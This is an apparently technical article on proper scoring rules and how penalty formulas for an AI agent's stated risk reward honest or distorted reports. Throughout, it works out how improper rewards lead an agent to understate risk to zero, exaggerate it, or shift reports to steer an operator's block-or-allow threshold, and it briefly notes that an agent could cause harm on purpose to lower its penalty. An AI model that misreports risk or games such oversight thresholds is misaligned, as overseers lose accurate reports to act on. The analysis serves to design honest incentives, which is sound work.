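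Savage worked with rewards instead of penalties, which turns the arch into a bowl-shaped, convex function $G = -H$ with its tangents below it. In Gneiting and Raftery's rigorous version, a score for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function in this way, and strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. Their result covers only scores whose penalties are finite, except possibly when a forecast calls an event impossible and it then happens. The function can have corners, where any line that touches the curve without crossing it can serve as the tangent.

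Different convex functions can produce the same incentives. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gets the Brier score from $t^2$, whereas the arch above corresponds to $t^2 - t$. The two functions differ by a straight line, which changes the penalty by an amount that depends only on the outcome, not on the report. Similarly, a designer could add 5 points to the penalty for every harm, whatever the agent reported, without changing the agent's best report.

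Schervish's description starts from decisions. Suppose an operator blocks a migration if the reported risk is above an approval threshold $c$. The penalty is $c$ for blocking a migration that would have been safe and $1-c$ for allowing one that loses data. If the risk is $p$, the average penalty is $(1-p)c$ for blocking and $p(1-c)$ for allowing, so blocking is better when $p$ is above $c$, which matches the operator's threshold.

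As a penalty on the report, the operator's cost is proper but not strictly proper. With a threshold of 20%, an agent that believes the risk is 10% has an expected penalty of 0.08 for any report up to 20% and 0.18 for any higher report, so the penalty gives it no reason to report 10% rather than 3% or 19%.

Averaging over many thresholds removes this freedom. Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score is a weighted mixture of these threshold penalties. For smooth formulas, the weight at each threshold is the same $w$ as before:

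$$L_1(r) = \int_r^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad L_0(r) = \int_0^r c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

These formulas set the penalty for a perfect report to zero. Setting $w(c) = 2$ gives the Brier score, with penalties $(1-r)^2$ and $r^2$. If every range of thresholds has some weight, any dishonest report leads to the wrong decision at some weighted thresholds, so the score is strictly proper. In Savage's picture, $w(c)$ equals $-H''(c)$, which measures how sharply the arch bends at $c$.

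*Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the mixture as a portfolio of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invest or to treat a patient, for someone who does not yet know which one they will face. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish with one of the earliest meaningful interpretations of the units of miscalibration, since a difference in score becomes a difference in the losses from decisions. The weights also explain why the log score penalizes understated small risks so heavily. It gives a weight of about 101 to a threshold of 1% and 4 to a threshold of 50%, whereas the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2.

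### What a dishonest report costs

The slope $(r-p)\,w(r)$ shows how much each further step away from honesty adds to the expected penalty. Adding up the steps from $p$ to $r$ gives the total cost of misreporting under a proper formula:

$$E(r;p) - E(p;p) = \int_{\min(p,r)}^{\max(p,r)} w(c)\,|c-p|\,dc.$$

For the Brier score with $r$ above $p$, this is

$$\int_p^r 2(c-p)\,dc = (r-p)^2,$$

and the same calculation with $r$ below $p$ gives the same answer. It matches the earlier algebra for the Brier score.

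If an agent believes the risk is 10% but reports 30%, an operator with a threshold of 5% or 50% makes the same decision either way. An operator with a threshold of 20% blocks the migration instead of allowing it, which raises the expected loss from 0.08 to 0.18. This increase of 0.10 is the distance between the threshold and the belief, which is the $|c-p|$ in the integral.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), which proves the formula, calls this penalty the "regret" of an estimate. Mathematicians call it a Bregman divergence, and Tan and colleagues call it the "miscalibration penalty". Unlike the regret signals that agent designers build, it can only be calculated from both the belief $p$ and the report. A system with only one report and one outcome cannot calculate it, but a proper score still imposes it on the agent on average.

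For a small misreport, the cost is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}w(p)(r-p)^2$. An agent that believes the risk is 10% and reports 9% therefore pays about 0.0001 extra under the Brier score and 0.0006 extra under the log score. (Buja and colleagues list the Brier score's weight as 1 instead of 2. That weight belongs to half the Brier score, which has the same best reports but half the cost of misreporting.)

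A strictly proper formula can still give a very weak incentive to report honestly. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, note that the curvature of a strictly proper score can be zero at isolated reports. With $w(c) = (c-0.5)^2$, for example, an agent that believes the risk is 50% but reports 60% raises its expected penalty by 0.000025, compared with 0.01 under the Brier score. Noise in training could easily hide such a small difference. A designer should therefore calculate how much misreporting raises the expected penalty at the risks that matter, as well as checking that $w$ is positive.

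### Testing on a grid

Many handmade formulas clip extreme values, round reports or add a bonus above some cut-off. Rounding and bonuses create jumps, where derivatives don't exist, and the derivatives on either side don't show how large the jump is. The designer can instead choose a grid of beliefs, calculate the expected penalty of every possible report for each belief, and see which report has the lowest. This also works for smooth formulas and helps catch mistakes in the algebra.

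```
beliefs = 0.001, 0.002, ..., 0.999
reports = every value the agent may state, such as 0, 0.001, ..., 1

for each p in beliefs:
    for each r in reports:
        E[r] = p * L1(r) + (1 - p) * L0(r)
    lowest  = smallest value in E
    best[p] = every r with E[r] within a rounding error of lowest
    gain[p] = p * L1(p) + (1 - p) * L0(p) - lowest

plot best[p] against p, and draw the diagonal best = p
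```

In the plot, every point for the Brier score lies on the diagonal. For the cubic penalty, the points lie above the diagonal (inflation) for beliefs under 0.5 and below it (deflation) for beliefs over 0.5. At a belief of 0.1, for example, the best report is 0.25. The `gain` values show how much the agent lowers its expected penalty by being dishonest, about 0.018 at that belief.

The program keeps every report that ties for best because ties distinguish proper formulas from strictly proper ones. For the operator with a 20% threshold, the plot has two solid blocks, one where the belief and the report are both below 20% and one where both are above. The diagonal runs through both blocks, so the honest report is always among the best but never the only one.

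Winkler's version of the log score, with its floor at 0.001, has a flaw that a grid can find but can also miss. The floor applies only when harm occurs, so lowering a report below it doesn't raise the penalty for harm but still slightly lowers the penalty when no harm occurs. An agent that believes the risk is 0.2% has an expected penalty of 0.0144 if it reports honestly and 0.0138 if it reports 0, so the floor rewards deflation. The same is true for all beliefs below about 0.27%. The derivative test misses this because the formula is an ordinary log score near 0.2%, which gives $D = 0$ and a positive $w$. A grid that tested beliefs only at whole percentages would miss it too. The grid should be finest around the risks that matter and include points on both sides of every cut-off in the formula.

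If the agent can state only certain values, such as whole percentages, its best report often can't equal its belief. Tan and colleagues prove that when the belief lies between two allowed values, the one just below it or the one just above it is always a best report under a proper score, though not necessarily the closer of the two. Suppose an agent believes the risk is 4%, and the nearest values it can state are 1% and 10%. Under the log score, its expected penalty is 0.1939 for reporting 1% and 0.1932 for reporting 10%, so the more distant value is slightly better. A gap between belief and best report therefore indicates a faulty formula only if an allowed value that the agent should have preferred lies between them.

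### What the test assumes

A formula that passes these tests rewards honest reports under four assumptions:

- **The agent minimises its expected penalty.** An agent that instead tries to avoid a very large penalty, or to beat a rival, can have a different best report. Training also has to preserve the size of the differences between penalties, which dividing by a group's standard deviation may not do.
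- **The report affects nothing else the agent cares about.** If a low report also gets an action approved, the agent will compare the value of approval with the cost of misreporting, and Lovén and Tarkoma treat approval as a second payment for the same report. The designer has to add any such payoff to the two curves before testing them.
- **The agent cannot change the outcome.** An honest agent's expected Brier penalty is 0.25 when it believes the risk is 50%, but an agent that causes the harm on purpose and reports 100% pays nothing. The test compares reports with the probability of harm held fixed, so it cannot detect this incentive. The report must not change the outcome either, for example by prompting a human to step in and prevent the harm.
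- **The system records the outcome correctly.** A strictly proper score rewards the probability that the system will record harm. If nobody notices half of all data losses, an agent that believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting 5%.

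## Which handmade formulas inflate, deflate or exaggerate risk

The same calculation gives the report that each common handmade formula rewards. Some formulas make it best for the agent to report either no risk or certain harm, even when it believes the risk is somewhere in between. Others shift each report by an amount the designer can calculate in advance.

### Absolute error

The distance penalty from the migration example, $|r-y|$, is better known as the absolute error. Its expected value is

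$$E(r;p) = p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + (1-2p)\,r.$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 0 for any belief below 50% and 1 for any belief above it, which is why reporting zero beat honesty in the migration example. The gain from dishonesty is greatest at a belief of 25%, where the expected penalty is 0.375 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of zero. An agent that believes a risk is 0.1% and one that believes it is 49% both do best by reporting 0, so nobody can tell their beliefs apart from the reports.

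Absolute error is a sensible penalty for many other predictions. If an agent predicts how many hours a repair will take, its best report is the median of the times it considers possible, a useful number. But when the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the median is also 0 or 1.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives absolute deviation as its example of an improper rule. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, nevertheless sketches a calibration reward for future training that is minus the absolute error against a single outcome. Rewarding an agent with the probability it gave to what happened creates the same incentives, because that probability is 1 minus the absolute error, $1-|r-y|$. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses this version as its example of a score that is not proper.

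### Absolute error with extra weight on misses

Designers often think that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm, and multiply the penalty by some number $k$ when harm occurs. The curves become $L_1(r) = k(1-r)$ and $L_0(r) = r$, and the expected penalty is

$$E(r;p) = kp + \bigl(1 - (1+k)p\bigr)\,r.$$

This is still a straight line, so the best report is still 0 or 1. The weight only moves the threshold between them from 50% to $1/(1+k)$. With $k = 3$ the threshold is 25%, so an agent reports a 24% risk as no risk and a 26% risk as certain harm. A designer who wants to hear about 1% risks might choose $k = 99$, but the agent would then score best by reporting every risk above 1% as a certainty.

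Rewards proportional to confidence have the same shape. *SEVA* uses weights of 0.15 for right verdicts and 0.10 for wrong ones, so $k$ is two thirds. The agent does best by claiming full confidence whenever it believes the risk of a wrong verdict is below 60%, and no confidence otherwise. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) uses a similar reward with adjustable weights, $\alpha$ for correct answers and $\beta$ for wrong ones. The model doesn't state its confidence there; the training program calculates it from entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. The expected reward is highest at maximum certainty whenever the risk of error is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 50% if the weights are equal.

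A formula can look just as improvised and still reward honesty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains models with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, the model gains 0.99 if right and loses 0.81 if wrong. Since $2c - c^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2$, this is the Brier score as a reward, plus one point for a correct answer. Without the squared term, the reward would be $2c$ for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the model would do best by always claiming full confidence.

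### Signed and one-sided penalties

The signed error $y - r$, as a penalty, makes 1 the best report for every belief. Reversing the sign makes it 0.

One-sided penalties do the same thing less visibly. If a designer penalises only underestimates, the agent's penalty is $1-r$ when harm occurs and zero otherwise. The expected penalty is $p(1-r)$, which the agent can reduce to zero by always reporting certain harm. If the designer penalises only overestimates, the expected penalty is $(1-p)r$, which the agent can reduce to zero by always reporting no risk. Squaring the errors doesn't help, since $p(1-r)^2$ is also zero at $r = 1$. Adding the two unsquared penalties gives the absolute error.

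Sahoo's experiment included a one-sided reward for certainty, which added up to 0.5 for words expressing high certainty, whether or not the answer was right. The main reward was for agreeing with wrong answers that Sahoo had planted in the prompts. After 750 training steps, Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to four answer options, so more certain wording alone would not have changed the calibration error. The report that a formula scores highest indicates the direction in which training pushes the model, but not how far a given amount of training will move it.

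### Squared error with extra weight on misses

If the designer weights misses in the Brier score instead, the curves are $L_1(r) = k(1-r)^2$ and $L_0(r) = r^2$. Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

$$kp(1-r) = (1-p)r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

The best report multiplies the odds of harm by $k$, just as unequal learning rates did for the controller's estimate. With $k = 3$, a 10% risk again becomes 25%. The report overstates rare risks by a factor of nearly $k$, so 1% becomes about 2.9%.

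This bias is much less damaging than the jump from 0 to 1, because different beliefs still lead to different reports. Anyone who knows $k$ can recover the belief with

$$p = \frac{r}{r + k(1-r)}.$$

With $k = 3$, the correction turns a report of 25% into $0.25/(0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1$. It assumes that training has brought the agent all the way to its best report. If the agent has moved only halfway to that report, or still reports honestly, the correction understates the risk.

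The weight can also be hidden in how a program averages. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examines a version of the Brier score that depends on how long a forecaster takes part in a question. In one of its examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the question's life and no chance afterwards. A forecaster gives a probability $x$ in the first half and, if the event hasn't happened by then, 0 in the second. If the event happens, the question closes and the forecaster's penalty is $(1-x)^2$. If it doesn't, the perfect forecasts in the second half dilute the earlier error, and the average penalty is $x^2/2$. The expected penalty is

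$$0.6(1-x)^2 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

Halving the penalty when nothing happens has the same effect on the best forecast as doubling it when something does, so $k$ is 2 and the best forecast is $1.2/1.6 = 75\%$. Under an ordinary Brier score, that exaggerated forecast has an expected penalty of 0.2625, compared with 0.24 for the honest 60%.

The same thing can happen to an agent that reports the risk at every step of a task, if harm ends the task early and the program averages the penalties over its steps. Averaging reduces the penalty for an early overestimate more in a long, safe run than it reduces the penalty for an early underestimate in a short, harmful one. The agent then does best by overstating the risk at the start. Adding up the penalties instead avoids this.

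Hathidara tried weights that vary from task to task. The "balanced" version of the reward gives the successes in a group of attempts the same total weight as the failures. If five of six attempts at a task fail, each failure has a weight of 0.6 and the success has a weight of 3, so $k$ is 0.2. If the agent correctly believes that the odds of failure are 5:1, the weights turn them into 1:1, and the best report is 50%. The best report is also 50% for any other group with both successes and failures, provided that the agent's belief matches the group's failure rate, so the reports no longer distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

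In practice, the trained agent's average reported risk was 0.84, almost the same as without the balancing weights, and did not drift to 50%. A likely reason is that all the attempts in some groups ended the same way, which left nothing to balance. Hathidara notes that each such group pushes the agent's reports toward that group's outcome.

### Other powers of the error

A designer who finds squaring too harsh or too mild may choose another power. For the penalty $|r-y|^m$ with $m$ greater than 1, the best report satisfies

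$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(m-1)}.$$

With $m = 2$, the exponent is 1 and the agent reports its belief. With $m = 3$, the exponent is one half, which pulls reports towards 50%, as in the cubic example where 10% became 25%. Higher powers pull reports further, and $m = 4$ turns 10% into about 32%. Powers between 1 and 2 push reports away from 50%. With $m = 1.5$, the exponent is 2, so odds of 1:9 become 1:81 and the agent reports a 10% risk as about 1.2%. This leaves out about seven eighths of the risk, even though the penalty looks like a compromise between absolute and squared error. At $m = 1$ or below, the best report is 0 or 1.

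Taking a square root can undo the squaring. Designers often report the root-mean-square error because it is on the same scale as the original reports. But for a single report, the root of the squared error is $|r-y|$, the absolute error again. Averaging over a batch before taking the root only reduces the problem. Suppose each batch contains ten migrations with independent 10% risks. An agent that reports 10% every time has an expected root-mean-square error of 0.267, while one that reports 0 every time has a lower error of 0.249. With a hundred migrations in each batch, the best constant report is about 9.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. A designer who wants the root for a dashboard can calculate it there and train on the squared errors.

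### Tolerance bands and relative error

Some designers add a tolerance band to avoid penalising small errors. A simple version gives a penalty of 1 unless the report is within 0.2 of the outcome. Since the outcome is always 0 or 1, any report between 20% and 80% is penalised. An agent that believes the risk is 30% is certain to be penalised if it reports honestly, but has only a 30% chance of being penalised if it reports any number from 0 to 20%.

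A gentler version penalises only the part of the absolute error that exceeds 0.2. Raising a report from 0 to 20% then adds no penalty if no harm occurs and reduces the penalty if it does, so the agent should report at least 20%. Beyond 20%, the penalty behaves like the ordinary absolute error. An agent with a belief between 0 and 50% does best by reporting exactly 20%, and one with a belief between 50% and 100% by reporting exactly 80%. This inflates a 10% risk and deflates a 30% one. Squaring the excess gives a best report of $0.2 + 0.6p$, which is biased towards 50% but still varies with the belief.

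Relative error is common in forecasts of sales or demand, where being off by ten units matters more if the total is small. It makes little sense for yes-or-no outcomes, because dividing the error by the outcome means dividing by zero whenever no harm occurs. Programmers get round this in different ways, which produce opposite incentives:

- If they add 0.01 to the outcome before dividing, the penalty is about $0.99(1-r)$ after harm and $100r$ after no harm. The best report is 0 unless the agent is more than 99% sure that harm will occur.
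- If they divide by the report instead, the penalty is $(1-r)/r$ after harm and 1 after no harm, for any report above zero. A higher report never costs anything, so the best report is always 1.

### A charge for reporting high risk

High risk reports take up reviewers' time, and a designer may discourage them by adding a charge of $\lambda r$ to the Brier score. The expected penalty becomes

$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2 + \lambda r,$$

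which is lowest at $r = p - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, every report falls by five percentage points. This hardly matters for a 70% risk, but it halves a 10% risk, and it makes 0 the best report for any risk of 5% or less. A charge that looks small beside the largest possible Brier penalty of 1 can therefore silence an agent about most of the risks it meets. A bonus for high reports has the opposite effect and raises each report by half the bonus rate, up to a limit of 1.

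### What the formulas do to common and rare risks

The table gives the best report for three beliefs.

| Penalty | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute error, misses weighted 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed error $y-r$, or underestimates only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed error $r-y$, or overestimates only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
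| Squared error, misses weighted 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Cubed error | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Error to the power 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Fixed penalty unless within 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Absolute error beyond 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Error divided by outcome plus 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error divided by report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score plus $0.1r$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

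Absolute error rewards an agent for understating risks below 50% and overstating those above. Most actions an agent takes are much less than 50% likely to cause harm, so in practice the agent nearly always understates risk. Extra weight on misses usually leads it to exaggerate risk instead. If an operator reviews every action with a reported risk above 10%, an agent that reports whatever scores best under absolute error will get reviews only for actions it believes are more likely than not to cause harm. Under squared error with misses weighted three times, it will get reviews for every action it believes has a risk above about 3.6%.

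The defect is also hard to see when harms are rare. If 2% of actions cause harm, an agent that always reports 0 has an average absolute error of 0.02, while an agent that honestly reports 2% has an average absolute error of 0.039. On a dashboard that shows this error, the agent that never warns anyone looks about twice as accurate as the honest one.

Earthquake forecasting has the same difficulty. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out that an improper score could give the smallest or the largest forecast the best average result, and that nobody knows the true probability of an earthquake to check the forecasts against. Its main example is the parimutuel gambling score, a published method for comparing forecasts, which it shows is proper only in a special case.

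An agent trained with an improper formula can still rank its risks well. Hathidara trained agents on recorded online-shopping tasks with several rewards, including absolute error, and measured how often a step from a successful episode had a higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 84% with absolute error and 86% with the Brier score, a difference well within the margin of error. But the measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether they were too high or too low. Even an agent that reported only risks of 0 or 1 could score well if it usually reported 1 in episodes that failed and 0 in episodes that succeeded.

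### Absolute error against a frequency

Absolute error distorts reports much less if the agent attempts the same task many times and the program compares the report with the fraction of attempts that caused harm. The best report is then the median of that fraction, which can fall between 0 and 1.

Suppose a coding agent rehearses a migration ten times on copies of the database. If the risk of data loss is 10%, the chance of no losses in ten rehearsals is 35% and the chance of exactly one is 39%. The median is one loss in ten, so the best report is the honest one, 10%. Its expected penalty is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for reporting 0. But if the risk is below about 6.7%, the median is no losses, so the best report is 0. At a risk of 5%, for example, the chance of no losses is 60%.

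More attempts lower this limit to roughly 0.69 divided by the number of attempts, so a designer would need 69 attempts before the best report for a 1% risk rose above zero. Squaring the difference between the report and the frequency would make the honest report best for any number of attempts, even one.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two kinds of target. The model makes eight attempts at each mathematics or coding problem and states its confidence after each one. The target for that confidence is the average of the attempt's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the fraction of the eight attempts that were correct. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the confidence and this target.

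The next table lists the best reports for a model that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Each report is given as the risk of a wrong answer.

| Target for absolute error | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frequency over ten attempts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Frequency over eight attempts | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
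| Half frequency over eight, half own outcome | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The mixture is less extreme than a single outcome but still understates risks below 50%. The calculation changes if the model knows how an attempt went. On a problem where it fails 40% of the time, its best risk report would be about 19% after an attempt it is sure was right and 75% after one it is sure was wrong. Honest reports would be 0% and 100%.

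Ma and colleagues support their method with a theorem that a model scores best when its confidence matches its success rate. The theorem assumes a strictly proper score, but Tan and colleagues point out that the reward Ma and colleagues use is not proper.

The method nevertheless lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. A rival method that uses the Brier score reached 0.139 and answered fewer problems correctly (56.5% compared with 60.8%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of absolute error, because Ma and colleagues also train the confidence separately from the answers. When they removed that separation, the calibration error rose to 0.258.

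Their tests of different mixtures come closer to isolating the target's effect, and the results don't follow the order that the incentives suggest. Using only each attempt's own outcome as the target gave a calibration error of 0.138, while using only the group's frequency gave 0.209. The frequency target did best on the easiest set of problems, with an error of 0.038, but had an error of 0.433 on one of the hardest, so the model may have learned something about the training problems that didn't carry over to harder ones. The 0.138 for single outcomes is also weak evidence of good calibration, because a model that only ever reports 0 or 1, and is right 86% of the time, has a calibration error of 0.14.

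The evidence is mixed on whether reports that cluster at a few values indicate a faulty formula. Ma and colleagues found that on mathematics problems their model's confidences varied smoothly, while those of the model trained with the Brier score collapsed towards the extremes. In tests on code, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that both methods produced reports concentrated on a few values, with correct and incorrect answers sharing the same ones. It attributes this to having the model write its confidence as text, and argues that no change to the reward can fix it. Clustered reports alone therefore can't show that a formula is faulty, so a designer has to check the formula itself.

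### Absolute error as a tie-breaker

Absolute error can also affect which system a developer chooses, even if no agent trains on it. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores the risk of each tool call before an agent makes it. They chose its settings mainly by how well the scores picked out the most dangerous calls, and used a weighted absolute error and the expected calibration error only to break ties.

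Their results show why absolute error should not have a larger role. On the main test set, the full system and a baseline called "No Audit", which gives every call a risk of zero, both had a weighted absolute error of 0.321. The targets are risk labels that Zhang and colleagues constructed, not observed harms, and 248 of the 450 calls are labelled "allow", with targets close to zero. Reporting no risk is therefore almost right for more than half the calls, which offsets the large errors on dangerous ones. Absolute error alone would give a developer no reason to prefer the full system, even though it was better at picking out dangerous calls, scoring 0.204 on that measure against the baseline's 0.169.

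## Building a regret signal that rewards honesty

A designer who knows which decisions the reports will inform can use the losses from those decisions to build a score that gives the agent no reason to misstate its belief. A controller reads the report and takes the action that would have the lowest average loss if the report were true. The designer then penalizes the agent by the loss that actually results. Misstating its belief can only push the controller towards an action that the agent itself expects to cause at least as large a loss.

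### Charging the agent for the decision

Write $C(a, y)$ for the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. Given a report $r$, the controller chooses the action $a_r$ that minimises $r\,C(a,1) + (1-r)\,C(a,0)$. An agent with belief $p$ therefore expects to pay

$$p\,C(a_r,1) + (1-p)\,C(a_r,0).$$

An honest report makes the controller choose $a_p$, which by definition minimizes this sum. No other report can do better, so the penalty is proper.

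Decision regret also subtracts the cost of the action that would have been best in hindsight, $\min_a C(a,y)$. The agent's expected value for this term is $p\min_a C(a,1) + (1-p)\min_a C(a,0)$, which doesn't depend on $r$. Subtracting it lowers the expected penalty of every report by the same amount, so decision regret is proper too.

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives this construction for any number of outcomes and concludes that it can turn almost any decision problem into a proper score. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) adds that a designer can multiply all losses by a positive constant, or add any amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best actions.

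In the backup example, making the backup takes 1 hour, and the expected delay without it is $20r$ hours, where $r$ is the reported risk. The controller should therefore make the backup when the reported risk is above 5%. An agent that believes the risk is 10% expects a delay of 1 hour if it reports honestly and 2 hours if it reports less than 5%.

The agent's penalty would also be 1 hour if it reported 6% or 90%, so the penalty is not strictly proper. In Savage's picture, which has one line for each action, the lower edge bends only where the best action changes. Here it bends once, at 5%, but more actions would add more bends. If the controller could also run an automated check that takes 0.2 hours and prevents three quarters of losses, the check would be the best choice for risks between about 1.3% and 16%. The agent would then have to place its report in the right one of three ranges.

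Even honest reports leave some regret, like the 0.9 hours in the backup example, so average regret can hide an improvement. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* gives an example in which the language model gpt-oss-20b navigates a grid. On grid positions the researchers kept out of the training data for their belief estimates, the model's expected regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670 after it reasoned. The part it could have avoided given its estimated beliefs fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but the part due to uncertainty rose. This split is approximate because the researchers estimated the beliefs from the model's internal activity.

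### Matching the threshold to the costs

Many controllers only block or allow. Suppose a miss, meaning an allowed action that causes harm, costs 3, and a needless block costs 1. Blocking has an expected cost of $1-p$ and allowing has an expected cost of $3p$. The two are equal at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+3} = 0.25,$$

so the controller should block when the reported risk is above 25%. In general, the matching threshold is the cost of a needless block divided by the sum of the two costs.

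If the controller uses another threshold, the penalty is no longer proper. Suppose it blocks an action only when the reported risk is 50% or more. An agent that believes the risk is 30% has an expected penalty of 0.9 if it reports honestly, because the controller allows the action. If it reports 50%, the controller blocks the action and the expected penalty falls to 0.7. The table shows which reports do best under three thresholds, when the controller blocks actions with a reported risk at or above the threshold.

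| Belief | Expected cost if blocked | Expected cost if allowed | Best report, 10% threshold | Best report, 25% threshold | Best report, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Under 10% | Under 25% | Under 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Under 10% | Under 25% | Under 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 10% or more | 25% or more | 50% or more |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 10% or more | 25% or more | 50% or more |

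Agents with beliefs between 25% and 50% inflate their reports when the threshold is 50%, and agents with beliefs between 10% and 25% deflate them when it is 10%. In both cases the misreport gets the controller to take the action that the stated costs favour, so the decisions may look fine while everyone else who reads the reports gets inaccurate risk estimates. The designer can move the threshold to match the costs, or change the costs if the threshold already reflects what the operator cares about.

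The designer also can't tell whether a block was needless, because nobody learns whether a blocked migration would have lost data. Dawid's result lets the designer avoid this problem by setting a penalty of 1 for every block, 4 for every allowed action that causes harm, and 0 for every allowed action that doesn't. Subtracting the lowest penalty possible in hindsight (1 if the action would have caused harm, 0 if not) gives the original penalties of 3 for an allowed harm and 1 for a needless block. The incentives are therefore the same, but the designer needs to know the outcomes only of actions that went ahead.

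This works because the penalty only requires the agent to report which side of the threshold the risk is on, which amounts to recommending an action. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues show that asking an expert for a recommendation can reveal the best action for a broad class of preferences. In their analysis, strict incentives for honest forecasts also require the decision-maker to choose at random, with some chance of taking every action, whatever the forecast. For a risky migration, that would mean occasionally allowing an action that the report says to block.

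### The regret weight in TeaParty

TeaParty, a software project for running teams of AI agents, uses a regret weight of 3. One of its agents, the "human proxy", predicts what a particular person would say about a piece of work. If the proxy is confident, it answers for that person. Otherwise, it passes the question on. *Human Proxy*, a page of the project's documentation, explains why wrongly approving work is worse than asking a needless question. Work that the person would have rejected can spread before anyone notices, while a needless question takes only a moment of attention. TeaParty's *Research Provenance* acknowledges that the weight borrows terms from Savage's regret theory without applying the full theory, and that the project set the number by hand.

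If a false approval is three times as bad as a needless question, the proxy should ask the person whenever the chance of rejection is above 25%. According to *Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, it asks when its confidence is below 0.8, which means a chance of rejection above 20%. This slightly lower threshold would match a weight of 4. The project uses the weight of 3 only in a running average for monitoring, and it has no effect on the proxy's confidence or on who answers the question. It therefore gives the proxy no incentive to report honestly or dishonestly.

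The project plans to test weights of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on 30 tasks each, but as of May 2026 it had not done so. *Asymmetric Regret Calibration* calls the current weight a guess. If the weight still affects only the monitoring average when the test runs, changing it won't change what the proxy approves.

The planned measure of total regret is also flawed because it multiplies false approvals by whichever weight is under test. The project expects about 15% false approvals and 10% needless questions with a weight of 1, and about 4% and 25% with a weight of 3. If these are shares of all decisions, the total regret per 100 decisions is 25 for a weight of 1 and 37 for a weight of 3, so the smaller weight looks better. If every false approval counts three times in both conditions, the totals are 55 and 37, so the larger weight looks better. To compare the settings, the test needs to apply the same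 fixed penalties to both.

### Averaging over thresholds

A single threshold isn't enough if several people use the reports, or if nobody yet knows what decisions they will inform. The designer can then penalize the agent by its average loss over many thresholds. Schervish describes such an average, which gives the Brier score when all thresholds have equal weight. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) derives the Brier score the same way, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes it as a uniform mixture of regret over different costs.

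Training on one random threshold at a time should create the same incentives as training on the average, but it may work much worse. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. First they gave the model a threshold $t$ for each problem and asked it to answer only if its confidence was higher. A correct answer earned 1, a refusal earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $t/(1-t)$. The threshold hardly affected whether the model refused, and the model often refused even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

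Wu and colleagues then asked the model to state a confidence, rescaled the rewards to keep them bounded, and rewarded the model with their average over all thresholds. With thresholds drawn uniformly, this gives the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a smoothed version of the expected calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.223 for a model trained only to be correct. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 75.5%. Averaging may not explain all of the advantage over random thresholds, since the researchers also changed the training algorithm and the size of the largest penalties. Still, the averaged score gives every reported confidence its own penalty, whereas with a random threshold the model learns only whether one decision was right.

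A designer who knows roughly where the important thresholds lie can give them more weight. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk predictions, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proposes ignoring thresholds outside a plausible range. But if a training penalty counts only thresholds between 1% and 20%, an agent that believes the risk is 50% can report anything from 20% to 100% without increasing its expected penalty. Giving all the other thresholds a small weight prevents this.

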